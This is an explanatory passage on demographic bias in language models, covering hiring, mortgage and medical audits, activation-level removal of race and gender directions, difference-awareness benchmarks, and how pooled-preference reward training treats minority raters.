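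Different signals of the same group can therefore lead to different conclusions. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice to GPT-5.2 and two smaller models. They signaled the user's race through a name, dialect, earlier conversations or an outright statement, and measured how much each signal changed the answers compared with the same question asked without any signal. These changes had a correlation of 0.98 between Black and White versions of the same kind of signal, but only 0.66 between different signals for the same group. GPT-5.2's legal advice favored Black users with some signals and White users with others.

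### Hiring audits

Most audits of hiring and lending take one file, change only the name or another sign of the group, and compare the model's decisions. A model that ignored the group completely would give both versions the same answer. These audits test for blindness rather than equal error rates, which they can't measure because nobody knows which invented applicants would have done the job well. The blind lender in the credit-band example would pass despite its unequal false negative rates.

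Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles each, matched to real job postings. The profiles in a pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. For 13 of the models they also compared male and female names, in 48,048 pairs. The table gives the gap in callbacks (invitations to a phone screen) for some of the models, in percentage points.

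| Model | White names minus Black names | Male names minus female names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.1 | +1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.4 | 0.0 (no significant gap) |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.1 (no significant gap) | +0.1 (no significant gap) |

The 2023 model favored White names somewhat more than human recruiters did in a large field experiment, where the gap was 1.6 points. Every later model either favored Black names, by up to 3.0 points, or had no significant gap. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training pushed the models past neutral and then back toward it. Their study can't test that explanation and includes only one model from 2023.

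Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no reliable gap in five newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. They sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the rates of positive decisions for Black and White names differed by 0.2 points.

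This null result is stronger for hiring than for the other two tasks. When the models ranked four job applicants, the data ruled out a penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 places. In lending and emergency care, the test could have missed penalties of up to 0.13 and 0.23 places. Being listed first improved rank by 0.11 places, which was roughly equal to or larger than any group difference.

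An audit can also create a gap. When Chen and Xiao forced models to choose between two résumés, minority candidates' selection rate in one version of the test was only 39% of Anglo candidates' rate. Most models were largely picking whichever résumé came first. Once the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of pairs, and the gap disappeared.

Language models disadvantage women more often in salary estimates than in interview decisions. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and planned 1,490,400 requests to five older models, including GPT-4o-mini. Every model gave the male versions higher salary estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the versions also differed in stereotyped wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. On 300 résumés with otherwise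 identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, and in one of the four when they acted as a senior expert.

Hiding the group label can still help when the label itself causes the gaps between groups. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six open-weight models on recruitment and traced the gaps mainly to the explicit statement of the candidate's group.

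### Lending and medical audits

The largest gaps come from a mortgage audit of four small open-weight models. For *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real applications from neighborhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They paired each one with a copy that gave the neighborhood the income level and minority share of a mostly White neighborhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. Each model evaluated both versions under four sets of instructions, for a total of 267,936 evaluations. Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the applications from Hispanic neighborhoods in New York and 34.0% of their copies.

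One set of instructions told the models to ignore the neighborhood, and another told them to act as fair-lending examiners. The table gives the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points.

| Model | No instruction | Ignore the neighborhood | Act as an examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

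The fourth model, Mistral-7B, had almost no gap in denials but listed more reasons for denying applications from minority neighborhoods. The finance model more often listed credit history as a reason for denying those applications, although the prompt contained no credit information.

A lender could avoid all of this by deleting two lines from the prompt, though removing the same information from a letter or résumé is much harder than removing it from a form. The gaps may overstate what a real system would do, because the models had no credit scores and the researchers did not use the prompt format the models were trained on, which may have weakened the effect of the instructions. Real lenders had refused all of these applicants, so the audit can't measure how often a model turns away good borrowers.

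Medical audits disagree. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models, some in several configurations, on 56 cases of patients in pain, varying race and sex by stating them or implying them with a name. None of 1,386 comparisons across the models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the few differences within single models favored Black patients. Pain ratings were equivalent to within one point out of ten. Decisions about opioids were less certain, since the smaller of the two studies could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than race or sex, with the same White male patient getting the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

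*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes an earlier audit by Omar and colleagues, in which nine models produced more than 1.7 million outputs on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for patients labeled LGBTQIA+ as for other groups, and sent patients labeled Black or homeless to urgent care more often. Only the label differed between versions of a case, so deleting it would remove these differences.

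Medical exam questions have known answers, so they can be used to measure errors as well as treatment. *FairMedQA* (2025) compares a model's accuracy on versions of the same case that differ in the patient's group. Young and Matthews report that the accuracy gaps on this benchmark ranged from 3 to 19 percentage points across 12 models. *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems* (2025) ran several demographic versions of each question through DeepSeek-R1-8B and took a majority vote, which reduced the gap in equal opportunity from 11 points to about 6. But accuracy rose only from 18.7% to 22.9%, still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so this is little evidence about models accurate enough to use.

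### Removing race and gender inside the model

A designer can try to remove the group from the model's internal workings instead of asking the model to ignore it. Each layer of a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Concepts often correspond to directions in the space of these numbers, so moving along one direction means, roughly, "more female" or "less female".

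Karvonen and Marks found the race direction by running the model on invented decision scenarios with signs of White or Black people. In each layer they took the difference between the two average activations, divided each number by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. Call this direction u, and let b be the point halfway between the two groups' averages along it. Whenever the model reads new text, the method replaces each activation v with

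v − (v · u − b) × u

where v · u is the position of v along the direction. If White examples average 3 and Black examples average 1, then b is 2, and every piece of text ends up at 2, whatever it was before. Everything at right angles to u stays the same. They did the same for gender.

They tested this on real résumés, after first showing how instructions not to discriminate fail. With a simple hiring prompt and such an instruction, the gaps in interview rates were under 2 points. Adding the name, location and published culture of a real company such as Meta raised the gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 points, in favor of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same setting. Letting these models reason first removed the gaps, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought the gaps back.

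The internal method cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue was an alumni group at a historically Black college, although the researchers had built the direction from other signs of race. Average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. The cost to other abilities, measured by a broad exam called MMLU, varied by model:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
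|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

Setting the position to zero instead of the midpoint badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

An instruction is easy to add and can be used with any model, including those that customers can reach only through a company's servers. The internal method needs access to the activations, and Karvonen and Marks tested it only on open-weight models. It also needs examples labeled by group, so group is hidden only at decision time, as with the adversarially trained X-ray models. The evidence covers Black and White candidates, and men and women, in hiring without detailed job descriptions. The tests measured how models treated candidates, but not error rates, because they did not establish which candidates deserved an interview.

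### Questions that depend on the group

Some questions have different right answers for different groups. A US store with a rule against headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap, and the US military draft has applied only to men. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) built a test of 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets for *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. Four sets cover facts, such as law or the make-up of occupations, and four cover values, such as which of two insults does more harm. In each set, the right answer distinguishes between the groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half.

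The first measure, difference awareness, is the share of the first half that the model gets right. The second, contextual awareness, is the number of those right answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of times the model wrongly picked out a group in the second half. A model that gets 600 of 1,000 right in the first half and wrongly distinguishes 200 times in the second has a difference awareness of 60% and a contextual awareness of 600/(600 + 200) = 75%. A model that always treated groups alike would make no mistakes in the second half but would have a difference awareness of zero.

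Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, which scored 95% or better on two standard fairness tests, rarely scored above 75% on difference awareness or contextual awareness. Models with higher MMLU scores had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Wang and colleagues think difference awareness depends more on how developers train models to behave, which would mean that training a model to treat all groups alike can make it worse at these questions. They did not test this by training models, but they gave three of the larger models four standard instructions against bias, and difference awareness fell in almost every case. When instructed to be fair, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that they were not.

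Telling models to notice differences had the opposite problem. They distinguished more often, including where they shouldn't.

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models first decide whether a situation calls for different treatment, and then answer the question. On the four question sets about values, this gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, with models as recent as GPT-5.6 Luna. Some of the gain may not be real, because most models gave very lopsided answers in the first step. Llama-3.1-8B answered that different treatment was called for in all 2,000 questions about affirmative action, while the answer key did so for half. On two of the sets, giving the model the wrong first-step answer barely changed its final answer.

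These scores are error rates on questions about groups, not error rates for the people in them. On the questions about values, an error means disagreeing with the test's designers, and someone who opposes affirmative action would grade many answers differently. Errors on the factual questions are harder to dismiss. They also reveal a gap in the evidence for internal removal, because a model that can no longer make the relevant distinction between a hijab and a baseball cap could still score almost as well on MMLU.

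### Training on pooled ratings

Developers usually train chat models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to score the preferred answers higher, and the chat model then learns to produce high-scoring answers. The reward model's input normally doesn't include who made each comparison, so it is group-blind.

Suppose 60% of raters belong to group A and prefer answer X, and 40% belong to group B and prefer answer Y. The standard reward model sets the difference between the two scores so that

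chance that a rater prefers X = 1 / (1 + e^(score of Y − score of X))

A 60% chance gives X a lead of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Training rewards the chat model for high scores and penalizes it, with weight β, for drifting from the original model. If the original model gave X and Y equally often, the trained one gives X at odds of e^(0.41/β) to 1. With a β of 0.1, that is 98% of the time, so a 60/40 disagreement almost disappears. The blind bank did something similar to groups C and D when it averaged two opposite patterns and applied the result to everyone.

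Pooling also discards how strongly people prefer one answer to another. According to *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), pooled comparisons rank each answer by its Borda count, the share of other answers that a typical rater would place below it. If group A, with 60% of raters, finds X better by 1 point and group B finds Y better by 10, Y is better by 3.4 points on average. X still wins, because each comparison records only which answer was better. The paper's example is a minority of low-income students who care a great deal about information on grants.

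Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. X would get a high score with probability 60% and a low one with probability 40%, so the developer can see that raters disagree. A cautious developer can choose answers by the low end of the range, which favors a third answer that both groups find acceptable. The method needs no group labels, but without them it can't show who disagrees.

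MaxMin-RLHF does need them. It trains a separate reward model for each group and then trains the chat model to raise the score of whichever group is worst off, an aim it shares with distributionally robust optimization. If X and Y are the only answers, this is what each approach gives, assuming that users are split like the raters:

| Approach | Group A gets its preferred answer | Group B gets its preferred answer | All users |
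|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward model | 98% | 2% | 60% |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chat model that knows the user's group | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Worst-group training narrows the gap by serving A much worse, and the finished model still can't distinguish A's members from B's. It also works poorly when the minority is small. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF came close to parity only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data, and that the minority's results got worse as its share shrank. *APPA* (2026) criticizes the approach for adjusting the model to one group at a time and ignoring the others. Its alternative gives every group some weight at each step and changes the weights during training, which improved both average and worst-group results.

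These results concern how well answers match each group's preferences, not error rates. Reward models can also make more errors on one group's language. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites a finding that they are on average about 4% less accurate on texts in African American Language (called African American English in the other studies). According to the same paper, texts in this dialect make up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training collections.
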